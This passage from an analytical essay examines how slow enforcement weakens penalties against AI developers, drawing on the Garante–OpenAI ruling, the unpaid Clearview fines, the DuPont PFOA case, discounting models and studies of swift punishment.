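Lawyers disagree about whether Ireland can now punish the launch. The law firm ADVANT Nctm, in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026), argues that the case has only moved to the Irish commission, which will presumably deal with the alleged violations. Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga, in *Establish, Then Escape?* (2026), doubt that it can. An authority leads because the company's base is in its country, and in their view that gives Ireland no power over conduct that ended before the base existed. If they are right, the ruling removed Italy's power to punish the launch without giving it to any other authority.

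Their argument is strongest for the bug. OpenAI had 72 hours to report it, and that deadline passed before the company had incorporated its Irish subsidiary. The argument is weaker for training on personal data, which may have continued long after February 2024. Ireland's Data Protection Commission has had the Garante's files on continuing violations since December 2024. If the commission opened a case then and took as long as it has on average for its largest fines, it would decide in mid-2028, about five and a half years after ChatGPT's release.

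Other companies could also use the ruling to end cases against them. Christakis and Monga point to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company that has no EU base and is under investigation by about a dozen European authorities. If DeepSeek opened an EU base and had it recognised a month before the first fine, the Rome court's reasoning would end every pending case. Nothing suggests that OpenAI set up its subsidiary for this purpose. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) says pressure from regulators pushed OpenAI and other AI companies to establish themselves in Europe.

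The Garante therefore lost its fine because it decided too slowly. If it had reached a final decision within eleven months of the bug, before Ireland recognised the subsidiary, OpenAI could not have won on this ground. An authority can lose a late penalty because a limitation period expires or because the company changes its circumstances while the authority is still deciding.

A single first-instance judge issued the judgment. In June 2026 the Garante could still appeal to Italy's supreme court, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026). Spain, Poland, France and several German states also opened investigations into ChatGPT in 2023, but by March 2026 no European authority except the Garante had published a final decision about its launch.

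The Garante has followed the same pattern with Replika, a companion chatbot. On 2 February 2023, it blocked the app's American developer, Luka, from processing Italian users' data. It sanctioned the company 26 months later in its *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025). Luka has challenged that decision in court.

### Clearview's unpaid fines

Clearview AI, an American company, copies photographs of faces from websites and social media and sells police forces a tool for searching them. In May 2021, activists filed complaints against it in France, Austria, Italy, Greece and the United Kingdom (Fortune, 2021). Clearview had no EU base, so each country's authority could act alone, and most did so quickly.

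Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined Clearview AI €20 million in February 2022, less than nine months after the complaints, and the Greek authority fined it the same amount that July. The French authority ordered it to stop in December 2021, fined it €20 million in October 2022 for not stopping, and fined it another €5.2 million in May 2023, according to Privacy International's *Challenge against Clearview AI in Europe*.

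The Dutch data protection authority opened its investigation of Clearview AI in March 2023 (JURIST, *Netherlands data protection authority fines US AI company 30.5M euros*, 2024). It decided on a €30.5 million fine in May 2024, according to Enforcement Tracker's *Clearview AI Inc*, and announced it in September. Fortune (2024) reported that the authority also threatened up to €5.1 million more if the violations continued.

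These five penalties total €95.7 million. By April 2025 Clearview had paid none of it, according to *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (2025), an investigation by the Greek newsroom Solomon and its Italian partner IrpiMedia.

Clearview has no offices or assets in the EU for an authority to seize, and no treaty obliges American courts to collect a European regulator's fine. Greece could not deliver the paperwork to the company. Its consulate in New York reported in September 2024 that nobody from Clearview had come to receive the document. Clearview argues that the GDPR does not apply to it because it has no customers in the EU. A Greek official told Solomon that the authority had imposed the maximum fine to name and shame the company and did not expect to be paid.

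Biometric Update's *Italian regulator holds out hopes to collect fine from Clearview AI* (2025) reports that the Italian authority was still pursuing Clearview and was asking the US Federal Trade Commission to help it notify the company officially. The Dutch authority tried to reach people it could punish more easily, warning Dutch organisations that using Clearview could bring them large penalties and looking into whether Clearview's directors were personally liable.

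Clearview did contest the UK case, which has moved slowly. The Information Commissioner fined it £7.5 million in May 2022. A tribunal ruled that UK data protection law did not cover what the company did, but a higher tribunal reversed that ruling in October 2025. The higher tribunal sent back the question of whether the fine should stand, according to RPC's *US-based Clearview AI is caught by the reach of UK data protection* (2026). In December 2025 it gave Clearview permission to appeal, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). More than three and a half years after the fine, the parties were still disputing whether the law applied.

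A fast decision does little to deter a developer if nobody can collect the penalty. Suppose that in the invented example European authorities impose half of the $5 billion penalty and American courts impose the other half. If the developer has no assets in Europe and ignores the European half, the threat is no stronger than a 50% chance of the full penalty, and releasing early becomes profitable.

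Few leading AI developers could do what Clearview did, because they want European customers and keep offices in Europe. Solomon's experts said that EU enforcement had worked in several high-profile cases against companies established there, such as Google, Amazon and Meta, though the Irish record suggests that it takes effect late.

### Grok and the American lawsuits

In August 2024 Ireland's Data Protection Commission went to the High Court to stop the social network X from using Europeans' public posts to train Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. X agreed to stop permanently, and the case closed in September without a fine. That June, the commission had secured a pause from Meta without going to court. Meta's plans to train models on Europeans' Facebook and Instagram posts were on hold for nearly a year.

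In the second case, the European Commission opened a formal investigation of X in January 2026 under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, after manipulated sexual images and possible child sexual abuse material appeared on the platform. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), published more than six months later, mentions the investigation but no decision. The EU has since adopted a ban on AI systems that generate such material. The ban applies from 2 December 2026, more than ten months after the investigation began.

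Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). The eight states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and either assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for younger users.

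Florida sued OpenAI three and a half years after ChatGPT's release. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, had objected to the lack of age checks within four months of the release, but it was enforcing a privacy law, whereas the states have to prove that OpenAI misled or harmed people.

### The cases compared

The table counts from the first known harm or complaint where there is a date for one, and otherwise from the first official step.

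| Case | Count starts | Fine | Time to fine | Payment and last reported position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Italy (released Nov 2022) | Bug, Mar 2023 | €15 million, Nov 2024 | 19 months | Nothing paid; annulled Mar 2026 |
| Replika, Italy | Block, Feb 2023 | Apr 2025 | 26 months | Under challenge in court |
| Clearview, Italy | Complaint, May 2021 | €20 million, Feb 2022 | 8 months | Unpaid in Apr 2025 |
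| Clearview, UK | Complaint, May 2021 | £7.5 million, May 2022 | 12 months | Further appeal allowed Dec 2025 |
| Clearview, Greece | Complaint, May 2021 | €20 million, July 2022 | 13 months | Unpaid in Apr 2025 |
| Clearview, France | Complaint, May 2021 | €20 million, Oct 2022 | 17 months | Unpaid in Apr 2025; €5.2 million added |
| Clearview, Netherlands | Investigation, Mar 2023 | €30.5 million, May 2024 | 14 months | Unpaid in Apr 2025 |
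| Grok training data, Ireland | Court action, Aug 2024 | None | – | X agreed to stop, Sept 2024 |
| Grok images, EU | Investigation, Jan 2026 | None reported | – | No decision reported by Aug 2026 |
| ChatGPT, Florida | Lawsuit, June 2026 | None reported | – | Lawsuit filed |
| ChatGPT, eight US states | Lawsuits, Oct 2026 | None reported | – | Lawsuits filed |

The seven fines took about 16 months on average, compared with 3.5 years for the large Irish ones. The most likely reason is that the companies had no recognised EU base when the cases began, so the authorities did not have to agree a decision with regulators in other countries. But the lack of a base also meant that nobody could collect from Clearview, and the Italian fine was undone because OpenAI later acquired a base. None of the seven fines had been paid at the last report.

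The sixteen-month average also understates how long AI cases take in general, because it leaves out cases that have not reached a sanction. The Grok image investigation will count only when it ends, and if it lasts four years, the average will rise. A fair estimate would have to include the time open cases have already taken, but there are too few cases here to make one.

These cases leave out harms that nobody has traced to an AI system. ChatGPT users could see strangers' conversation titles on their own screens, and newspapers exposed Clearview. A model that gave a fraudster useful advice would leave no such visible evidence, so the short detection lags in these cases don't show how long that kind of harm would stay hidden.

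The cases also concern privacy and consumer protection, and none involves damage on the scale of the invented example. A $5 billion disaster would attract more investigators and political pressure than a leaked list of chat titles. But the developer would have far more reason to contest every step, and proving that the AI system caused the disaster could be much harder than proving that a privacy notice was missing. It isn't clear whether sanctions would come sooner or later than in these cases.

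### First steps under the AI Act

The AI Act is the EU law that deals most directly with harm on that scale. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Providers of the most advanced models must address risks such as chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

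The four lags do not include the time the law itself takes to come into force, which also delayed these powers. The rules for new general-purpose models applied from August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them for another year. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini in WSGR Data Advisor (2026). A model released alongside ChatGPT in November 2022 and still on sale would therefore have been on the market for almost five years before it had to comply.

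The AI Office can demand documents, test models, order corrections, request a model's withdrawal in serious cases, and impose fines. It prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", in which it discusses its concerns with the provider, and it uses its formal powers if those talks fail.

*EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that on 1 September the Commission sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies about safety, security and copyright. This news article is weak evidence for the claim, and the Commission's 2 August announcement cannot confirm it because it predates the requests. A company that receives a request must answer accurately, though the request does not accuse it of wrongdoing. The company can be fined for refusing or giving false information, without the AI Office first having to prove that its model is dangerous.

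## What a late penalty is worth when the decision is made

In the invented example, a $5 billion penalty that is sure to come deters the developer because it follows the harm immediately. With delays as long as the Irish ones, the AI Office would reach its decision a little over six years after the release. Suppose the developer knows that it will pay in full for any harm, but in year six. A company that owes money in six years can invest a smaller sum now and let it grow, so the debt counts for less in its decision than the same debt due immediately.

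### Discounting a penalty with a known date

Let F be the penalty, p the chance that the developer has to pay it, t the number of years until payment, and r the discount rate, the yearly rate at which the decision-maker marks down later money. The present value of the expected penalty is

p × F / (1 + r)^t.

With no delay, t is zero and this is Becker's expected penalty. At a discount rate of 15%, a dollar due in one year is worth 87 cents today and a dollar due in six years is worth 43 cents. The $5 billion penalty, due in six years, is therefore worth $2.16 billion on the day of the decision, and a 10% chance of owing it has an expected cost of $216 million. Releasing now earns $300 million more than waiting, so the developer expects to come out $84 million ahead. Without the delay, the expected penalty would be $500 million, which is more than the developer gains by releasing now.

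At a 15% discount rate, the penalty stops deterring the developer once the delay exceeds about 3.7 years. If the developer appeals and pays almost nine years after the release, the expected cost falls to $142 million.

A larger penalty could make up for the delay. Money grows by a factor of 2.31 over six years at 15%, so a penalty of $11.6 billion restores the full expected cost of $500 million. If the authority catches only half of the developers that cause such harm, the harm-over-probability rule doubles the penalty to $23.1 billion. A legislature that only wanted to stop this release would need a penalty of $6.9 billion if it were certain.

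### When nobody knows the date

Usually neither the developer nor the authority knows when someone will trace the harm to its cause. A simple way to model this is to assume a constant yearly detection rate, λ. If λ is 0.2, detection takes five years on average. Detection has to come within the limitation period, L, and the developer pays A years after detection, most of which is decision lag.

The chance that detection comes in a short interval dt, t years after the harm, is λe^(−λt)dt. The developer then pays at time t + A, and a dollar paid at that time is worth e^(−r(t + A)) today. Here r is a continuously compounded rate, and 0.14 corresponds to 15% a year. Adding up these values for every possible detection date from zero to L gives the fraction of the penalty that is left at the time of the decision:

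λ/(λ + r) × (1 − e^(−(λ + r)L)) × e^(−rA).

The first factor reflects the wait for detection, the second the limitation period and the third the wait for a ruling. With λ = 0.2, r = 0.14, L = 5 and A = 3, the factors are 0.59, 0.82 and 0.66, and their product is about 0.32. The expected penalty in the example falls from $500 million to $158 million, and restoring the original value would take a penalty of $15.8 billion.

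About 37% of developers in this model escape the penalty because nobody finds the cause within five years. Without discounting, the expected penalty would therefore be 0.63 of its full amount, and discounting cuts that in half.

Abolishing the limitation period would raise the developer's expected cost to $193 million, doubling the detection rate to $227 million, and ruling instantly after detection to $240 million. None of these reforms would deter the developer alone. Doubling the detection rate and ruling instantly would together raise the expected cost to $345 million, which is enough to deter the developer. Faster detection alone would be enough only if authorities traced the cause within about eight months on average.

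In this formula, doubling the fine always doubles its deterrent value, which makes fines look more useful than detection. In *Time and Punishment*, an early model of crime over time, Davis (1988) assumed that someone who offends more often is caught sooner and so discounts income from crime more heavily. Under that assumption, however, a higher chance of capture deters more than a comparable increase in punishment, whatever the offender's attitude to risk. The results probably differ because of the kind of offence. A developer that makes one early release has its $300 million no matter when the authority catches it, whereas a company that breaks a rule every month has future income to lose. Davis's result therefore fits a developer that keeps releasing untested systems better than it fits the one in the example.

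The constant detection rate is also a simplification. Investigators may look hardest just after a disaster, in which case a cause they miss in the first year could stay hidden for decades.

### Whose rate applies

The result in the example depends on the 15% discount rate. With a six-year delay, the penalty deters only if the rate is below 8.9%, and there are good arguments for rates above and below that.

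The argument for a low discount rate is that a careful company could prepare for the debt by buying US government bonds. The ten-year yield was 5.06% in early December 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *10-Year Treasury Yield Climbs to 5.06%, Resetting Borrowing Costs* (2026). At that rate, the developer would have to set aside about $3.7 billion today to be sure of having $5 billion in six years, so a 10% chance of owing the penalty costs $372 million and the threat works. Textbook finance supports this approach if the size of the penalty doesn't depend on how the economy is doing, because the discount rate is supposed to reflect the risk of the payment itself.

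Companies mostly use higher rates for their own decisions. Gormsen and Huber (2023), in *Corporate Discount Rates*, had a team read 74,000 paragraphs from companies' calls with investors and analysts, and recorded every case in which a manager stated the minimum return the company required on new projects. This minimum, known as the hurdle rate, averaged 15.7%. The companies put their own cost of capital, the return their lenders and shareholders expect, at 8.4% on average. In 2014, for example, the software company Intuit reported a cost of capital of 9% to 9.5% and a hurdle rate of 15%.

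Part of the gap arises because many companies leave head-office costs out of a project's forecast and raise the hurdle to compensate. Among companies that counted all of these costs, the average hurdle was 11.4%. A fine carries no head-office costs, so 11.4% is probably the better guide to how such a company would discount one. Even at that rate, the penalty in the example would fail to deter.

A company's hurdle rate also hardly responds to changes in its cost of capital within two years, so a rise or fall in interest rates would do little in the short run to change what a late penalty is worth to people using that rate. Gormsen and Huber (2025), in *Firms’ Discount Rates and Investment*, report that the average gap between hurdle rates and the cost of capital at American companies grew from 3 percentage points in 2002 to 5 in 2020.

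This evidence is limited here because it covers listed companies, few of which resemble an AI developer, and because it concerns investments. A company's lawyers may treat a possible fine quite differently from how its finance staff treat a new factory.

One deal suggests that AI developers may pay more than average for capital. The Next Web's *OpenAI closes The Deployment Company* (2026) reports that OpenAI guaranteed private-equity investors 17.5% a year for five years in a joint venture that sells OpenAI's products to businesses. A developer that expects to pay 17.5% for money has a strong reason to prefer paying later. But the investors also agreed to give OpenAI access to the companies they own as potential customers, so part of the 17.5% pays for that access.

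A human decision-maker may also be present-biased, meaning that he discounts anything that isn't immediate by an extra amount, however short the wait. Friehe and Miceli (2023), in *Celerity of punishment and deterrence*, study how discounting and present bias affect the deterrent value of swift punishment. An executive who discounts at the government bond rate and takes a further 30% off any cost that isn't immediate would value the year-six penalty at only $260 million and would release the system. Moving the penalty to year one would raise that to $333 million, which is enough to deter him, though the 30% reduction would still apply.

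*The Optimal Deterrence of Crime* (2019) applies a similar idea, hyperbolic discounting, to drunk drivers. It concludes that a delayed punishment has to be longer to have the same effect, and that for people who discount heavily, how soon a punishment starts matters more than how severe it is. Present bias describes drunk drivers better than it describes a board with a finance department. Experiments on timing have also produced less tidy results. *Efficient Institutions and Effective Deterrence* (2020), for example, found a non-monotonic relation between delay and deterrence.

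The developer may not exist in six years. If it has a 10% chance of failing each year, it has a 53% chance of surviving to pay, and the expected cost of the penalty drops to $198 million even when discounted at the bond rate. A 3.5% yearly chance of failure would be enough to stop the penalty from deterring the developer. Lenders and shareholders already demand a higher return from a company that might fail, so adding this risk to a high cost of capital would count some of the risk twice.

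Finally, the people deciding may believe that AI will soon change the world so much that an ordinary fine will no longer matter. They might expect their company to become so rich that $5 billion is trivial, or expect the courts to lose their power over it. Mathematically, this belief works like the risk of failure. At the bond rate, someone who sees a 20% chance of such a change within six years already has reason to release early. The belief could also make an executive more careful, if he thinks the same change would make a dangerous system far more destructive. Outsiders can't measure the belief, and no legislature could sensibly calculate a fine from it.

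| How the decision-maker values a penalty in year six | Expected cost | Outcome with a $300 million gain |
|---|---|---|
| Government bond yield, 5.06% | $372 million | Waits |
| Average perceived cost of capital, 8.4% | $308 million | Waits, barely |
| Average hurdle rate with all overhead counted, 11.4% | $262 million | Releases |
| Average hurdle rate, 15.7% | $208 million | Releases |
| OpenAI's guaranteed return, 17.5% | $190 million | Releases |
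| Bond yield, with 30% off for present bias | $260 million | Releases |
| Bond yield, with a 10% yearly chance of failure | $198 million | Releases |
| Bond yield, with a 50% chance that AI makes the fine irrelevant | $186 million | Releases |

A penalty equal to the harm therefore deters a patient, stable company that expects the world to stay roughly as it is, but an AI developer may be impatient and unstable and may expect the world to change a lot.

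### DuPont's choice in 1984

DuPont faced a similar choice, with a much longer delay. It made Teflon, the non-stick coating, with a compound called PFOA, which it released into the air, soil and water around a plant in West Virginia from 1951 to 2013. Shapira and Zingales (2026), in *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, used thousands of documents from the later lawsuits, including internal records, to work out what the company knew and what each of its options was worth.

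In 1981 DuPont monitored seven babies whose mothers worked with the chemical PFOA, and two had birth defects. By 1984 it knew that PFOA was toxic, did not break down in the environment and built up in human blood. That year it also found PFOA in tap water near the plant. In May 1984, nine heads of business units met to decide whether to stop using PFOA, keep using it but install an incinerator to cut emissions, or carry on as before. The medical and legal departments favoured stopping. The executives chose to carry on as before, and DuPont then more than doubled production.

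Stopping would have put at risk $100 million to $200 million of profit a year, which Shapira and Zingales value at about $1.1 billion in 1984 money. The incinerator would have cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run, or $18.8 million in 1984 money. They estimate that PFOA did $369 million of harm, counting only six diseases among the 70,000 people in the nearest water districts. Under Learned Hand's test, a company that declines to spend $18.8 million to prevent most of a $369 million harm is reckless in the economic sense.

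West Virginia fined DuPont $200,000 in 1997. In 2005 the company paid $107 million to settle a class action over drinking water, agreed to health studies and medical monitoring worth about $350 million, and paid the Environmental Protection Agency $16.5 million for withholding information. In 2017 it settled about 3,500 personal injury suits for $670 million. Shapira and Zingales discount these sums at 9.8%, the yield on short-term US government debt in 1984, and get a 1984 value of about $100 million. Even if executives in 1984 had foreseen every payment, they would still have expected to save money by skipping the incinerator as long as they put the chance of being caught and punished below 19%.

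Discounting each payment from its own date gives $97 million, so the $100 million figure is about right. About two-thirds of that value comes from the 2005 payments, even though the 2017 settlement was larger. The article also equates a $1 billion sanction in 2017 with $100 million in 1984, but at 9.8% it would have been worth about $46 million. Shapira and Zingales calculate that payments arriving twenty years sooner would have been worth $746 million, but at the same rate the figure is about $650 million. Neither error affects the argument that delay removed most of the threat.

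The discount rate matters more. Shapira and Zingales use 9.8% for the sanctions because they assume the size of a legal penalty doesn't depend on the economy, and 17.1% for the Teflon profits because profits are risky. That distinction is standard in finance, but many companies apply one rate to everything. The 9.8% is also a three-month rate. The article's appendix gives the ten-year rate at the time of the meeting as 13.5%, which better suits payments decades away. The next table recalculates the result. Its last column applies the same rate to the incinerator's running costs, after subtracting expected inflation of 4.2%, as the article does.

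| Discount rate | Sanctions in 1984 money | Break-even chance, incinerator at $18.8 million | Break-even chance, one rate for everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.8% | $97 million | 19% | 19% |
| 13.5% | $43 million | 43% | 27% |
| 17.1% | $21 million | 90% | 42% |

At a discount rate of 17.1%, DuPont would have needed to be about 90% sure of punishment before an $18.8 million incinerator paid for itself. If the company had also discounted the incinerator's future running costs at 17.1%, the threshold would have been 42%. The 19% threshold is the lowest in the table, so Shapira and Zingales chose the rate least favourable to their own conclusion.

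### Could DuPont have expected to be caught?

Nobody knows what chance of punishment the executives had in mind, and no document shows them doing this calculation. Shapira and Zingales argue that it was probably below 19%. When the Environmental Protection Agency offered chemical companies a limited amnesty in 1991 for risks they had failed to report, it received 11,000 reports, four times as many as in the previous fifteen years combined. Companies had evidently been withholding many reports without being caught.

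They also argue that DuPont was caught only because four unlikely things happened. First, a farming family whose cattle had died found a lawyer, Robert Bilott, through a family connection. He normally defended chemical companies, so he knew how to find one passing mention of PFOA in tens of thousands of pages. Second, DuPont's managers and one of its own lawyers had written frankly about PFOA in emails before they understood that a court could make the company hand them over. Third, West Virginia's highest court had just begun to allow people exposed to a dangerous substance to claim the cost of medical monitoring before they fell ill. Fourth, Bilott's team spent $70 million of the class-action settlement on a health study, paying $400 to each resident who gave blood and answered questions. About 65,000 people took part, and the results linked PFOA to six diseases and led to the later $670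 million settlement. If each event had an independent 50% chance, the chance of all four was about 6%.

This calculation is weaker evidence of a low detection probability than it seems. Any particular route to detection looks unlikely in retrospect because it consists of many small accidents. The relevant probability for the 1984 decision was the chance of being caught by any route, including a leak from an employee, a university study of local cancers or a more determined regulator. The emails also mainly affected how severely DuPont was punished, by helping the residents win punitive damages. The amnesty is better evidence of a low detection probability than the four events are.

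The calculation also assumes that executives foresaw the payments exactly, although they could have feared much larger ones. It sets the damage to DuPont's reputation at zero, and any such damage would lower the break-even chance. It stops in 2017, and further PFOA costs may follow. Shapira and Zingales expect these costs to make little difference because they are so remote. At a 9.8% discount rate, each extra billion dollars paid in 2025 would add about $22 million to the 1984 value, so $4 billion would cut the break-even chance from 19% to about 10%. A few billion dollars would therefore matter, but only a very large sum would make the threat strong.

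DuPont is also a single case. Shapira and Zingales chose it because a respected company with a long-term outlook seemed unlikely to behave this way, and they make no claim about how common such behaviour is. Their 2017 working paper called the polluting "a rational decision", while the 2026 article claims only that it "may very well have been" the best choice for shareholders. The more careful wording is right, because the case shows that a penalty of over a billion dollars can be too weak to justify an $18.8 million precaution, but not that this is why DuPont skipped it.

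An AI developer's delay would probably be shorter than DuPont's 33 years, which weakens the comparison. But an AI developer could use one of DuPont's tactics just as effectively. In 1991 DuPont's scientists asked for money to study the effects of PFOA, and executives decided to "do the study after we are sued". A developer that postpones a safety evaluation in the same way makes the cause of a later harm harder to find and adds years to the detection lag.

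### Interest from the date of the harm

After the first facts about PFOA came out, DuPont took about sixteen more years to pay its largest bill. Shapira and Zingales attribute some of that time to ordinary legal process and some to deliberate delay, including motions and appeals without merit. Prejudgment interest is the obvious remedy. This is interest that a court adds to an award for the time between the harm and the judgment. If the court adds interest at a yearly rate i, the expected penalty becomes

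p × F × (1 + i)^t / (1 + r)^t.

When i equals r, the two growth factors cancel, so the delay doesn't change the expected cost at the time of release. In the example, interest at 15% increases the $5 billion to $11.6 billion by year six, and the expected cost at release is again $500 million. The developer then has no financial reason to drag out the case.

Interest below the developer's discount rate offsets only part of the delay. If the developer discounts at 15% and the court adds 5% interest a year, the expected cost is $290 million, just below the $300 million gain. Interest above 5.6% would deter this release, but the penalty would still be less than the harm. Interest above the developer's discount rate would make the penalty more costly with each month of the case, which would discourage delay but also punish a company that appeals in good faith and loses.

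Most American courts award simple interest, which accrues only on the original sum, but companies borrow and lend at compound interest, which also accrues on earlier interest. The difference is modest over six years. At 15%, simple interest would bring the expected cost to $411 million and compound interest to the full $500 million. But over 33 years at 9.8%, as in DuPont's case, compound interest multiplies a debt by almost 22 and simple interest by only 4.2.

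Victims often get no interest. Most US states cap it, and many courts are reluctant to use it for deterrence. Under the Ohio law that applied to the suits against DuPont, plaintiffs had to show that they had wanted to settle and that the company had never considered it. A defendant can nearly always say it considered settling. Lawyers for victims have little reason to fight over interest when the main award is still in doubt, and most cases end in a settlement, where no judge calculates interest.

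Shapira and Zingales propose easier conditions, compound interest, and a rate equal to the company's cost of debt, meaning what lenders charge it. They reason that a defendant who delays payment is in effect borrowing from its victims, who carry the risk that it can't pay. They add that the rate could be even higher, because lenders can restrict a borrower's dividends and victims cannot. The cost of debt is also practical to use because a court can look it up, whereas a company sets its own hurdle rate and could misreport it.

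A company's cost of debt will usually be lower than its hurdle rate, so it would still gain something from delay. If the developer borrows at 8% and has a 15% hurdle rate, compound interest on the penalty at 8% raises the expected cost from $216 million to $343 million. That is enough to deter the release in the example but still well below the $500 million harm.

Rules that add interest to damages would not automatically apply to fines, but legislatures could extend them. The US Environmental Protection Agency already does something similar with violators' gains, compounding the money they saved by not complying.

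Interest cannot correct for violators who are never caught. If the authority catches half of them, the expected cost is $250 million even when the interest rate matches the developer's discount rate, and the developer releases early. Interest also doesn't remove present bias. An executive who takes 30% off every cost that isn't immediate would value the penalty at $350 million even with interest at exactly his own discount rate, and at the full $500 million only if it came at once.

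## Whether speed itself deters

In the invented example, delay weakens the penalty because the developer discounts it. The Italian philosopher Cesare Beccaria gave a different reason why speed matters, arguing in 1764 that the shorter the time between a crime and its punishment, the more firmly people connect the two. Criminologists call the speed of punishment celerity. Becker's formula includes the two other properties they study, certainty (the chance of punishment) and severity (its size), but not celerity.

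Whether Beccaria was right affects the choice of remedy. Interest on a late penalty can restore the value that discounting removes, but it can't restore a faded mental connection between the offense and the penalty. If people respond mainly to speed, an authority should act quickly even when the late penalty seems large enough.

### Why swiftness is hard to isolate

The political scientist James Q. Wilson remarked that parents don't tell a misbehaving child that he has a 50-50 chance of being grounded in nine months' time. That threat is both uncertain and late, so we can't tell from its weakness whether the uncertainty or the delay matters more. Reforms of real punishments usually change both at once, because an authority that acts faster tends to act more often too.

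The best-known example is Hawaii's Opportunity Probation with Enforcement (HOPE), which Judge Steven Alm started in 2004. People on probation stay out of prison on condition that they obey rules such as not using drugs. According to *Managing Drug Involved Probationers with Swift and Certain Sanctions* (Hawken and Kleiman 2009), drug tests in ordinary probation were infrequent, results came slowly, and sanctions were rare but could mean months or years in prison. Under HOPE, officers tested people often and at random, arrested violators immediately, and brought them before a judge who usually sent them to jail for a few days.

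Hawken and Kleiman evaluated the programme with a randomised trial of 493 people, two-thirds of whom were assigned to HOPE. According to the National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the US Justice Department, HOPE participants were 53% less likely than the control group to have their probation revoked. They also served or received sentences 48% shorter on average. HOPE made punishment swifter, more certain and less severe all at once, so the trial can't show which change mattered, though many people took it as proof that swift punishment works.

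In 2012 researchers began a larger trial with 1,504 people in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas. CrimeSolutions, the Justice Department's catalogue of evaluated programmes, rates the result "Ineffective". Across the four sites, HOPE made no significant difference to arrests or new convictions, though arrests fell in Arkansas and Texas. HOPE participants were less likely to fail a drug test but had more probation violations, perhaps because officers were watching them more closely.

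Poor execution probably doesn't explain the result, since every site met a basic standard on at least nine of the eleven elements that defined the programme. But some sites did not hold hearings quickly, so the trial was not a clean test of whether swiftness deters.

Andersen (2020) found that young offenders in Denmark reoffended more after a change that shortened the time between charge and imprisonment. Dušek and Traxler (2024) point out in *Swiftness and Delay of Punishment* that this result mixes the effect of speed with the effects of the offenders' age and the time they spent locked up.

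### Speeding tickets that arrived late

Dušek and Traxler found a setting where little besides the timing of the penalty varied. In 2014 Říčany, a town near Prague, installed speed cameras on five commuter roads. The cameras recorded every car's average speed over several hundred metres, including cars that obeyed the limit, so the researchers could compare the same car's driving before and after a ticket. They focused on first tickets for exceeding the limit by 14 to 23 kilometres an hour, which carried a fine of about $40.

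The first set of delays was accidental. The cameras started recording before the national police approved them, so the town could not send tickets at first, and the police approved some cameras weeks before others. Then a fifth, busier camera overwhelmed the office, and the median delay rose from 5 days to 90. This period produced 14,250 tickets. In October 2015 the researchers and the town changed the office software to shuffle each day's cases. One clerk sent a random share of the tickets within four days, while the rest typically waited two to four weeks. This second period produced 11,250 tickets.

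Drivers slowed down as soon as a ticket arrived and kept to the lower speed for the next 24 weeks. The share of trips above the limit fell by 44% in the first period and 34% in the second. There was no robust difference in how much drivers slowed down between those who waited three months for a ticket and those who waited a week or two.

Delay did affect whether people paid. When the town sent a ticket within four weeks, about 72% of drivers paid by the deadline, which was 15 days after delivery. When the town took longer, on-time payment fell by 7 to 9%, or 5 to 7 percentage points. There was weaker evidence that sending tickets within a day or two increased on-time payment.

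Dušek and Traxler explain the difference by what a driver learns from a ticket. He learns from any ticket that the cameras work and that speeding costs money, and its date adds little. He learns much less about what happens to people who don't pay, so he may take a three-month delay as a sign that the town is badly organised and unlikely to chase him. A one-year limit on collection is a less likely explanation. If people had been holding out until the limit passed, on-time payment should have kept falling as the delay grew, but it stayed about the same after the first drop.

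The researchers also asked scholars who had published on crime what they expected. Of the 255 who answered, 48% thought swiftness played a major role in deterring offenders and 24% a minor one, although more than half of those asked about the evidence said it was scarce or that they knew of none. Told that a ticket sent within two weeks cut the share of speeding trips by 10 percentage points, the scholars predicted an average cut of 15.6 points for tickets sent within four days and 6.6 points for tickets sent after four to eight weeks. Both predictions were wrong, but their median prediction for late payment, a fall of 5 points, was about right.

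These results count against Beccaria's theory, at least for delays of up to three months, but they are much weaker evidence about discounting. At a discount rate of 15% a year, a 100-day delay reduces a fine's present value by less than 4%. If deterrence fell in proportion, the 11-point drop in speeding would shrink by less than half a point, which is too small to detect because the study's estimates are only precise to about 2 points. The results are therefore consistent with drivers discounting at the same rate as the developer in the invented example.

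The study also measures only specific deterrence. It can't show whether drivers would speed more in the first place if they expected tickets to take three months, because most drivers had no way of knowing how long a ticket would take.

### Dread

Waiting for a punishment can itself be unpleasant, so a delay could make the threat stronger. Jaynes and Wilson (2022), in *Dreading delayed punishment*, suggest that people may prefer an immediate sanction to a delayed one to avoid the wait.

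*Efficient Institutions and Effective Deterrence* tested this idea in a laboratory at Harvard with 296 people. In each of 28 rounds, a computer drew one of 32 cards and the subject guessed which one. A correct guess earned $1 and a wrong one 40 cents. In four of the rounds, a subject could cheat, which guaranteed the $1 but took $5 from a pool for a medical charity. The experimenters paid out only one subject's pool per session, chosen at random. Cheaters had a 25% chance of being caught. Those who were caught lost $1 and were suspended for one round, starting with a 60-second wait.

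The experiment varied when cheaters learned whether the investigation had caught them, and separately how long they then waited for the punishment.

| Cheater learns the outcome | Punishment follows | Share of opportunities used to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| In the same round | 1 round after cheating | 38.2% |
| In the same round | 3 rounds after cheating | 53.2% |
| 2 rounds later | 3 rounds after cheating | 50.4% |
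| 2 rounds later | 5 rounds after cheating | 37.5% |

The group with the longest delay cheated about as little as the group punished immediately. If people simply gave punishment less weight the later it came, the longest-delay group would have cheated most.

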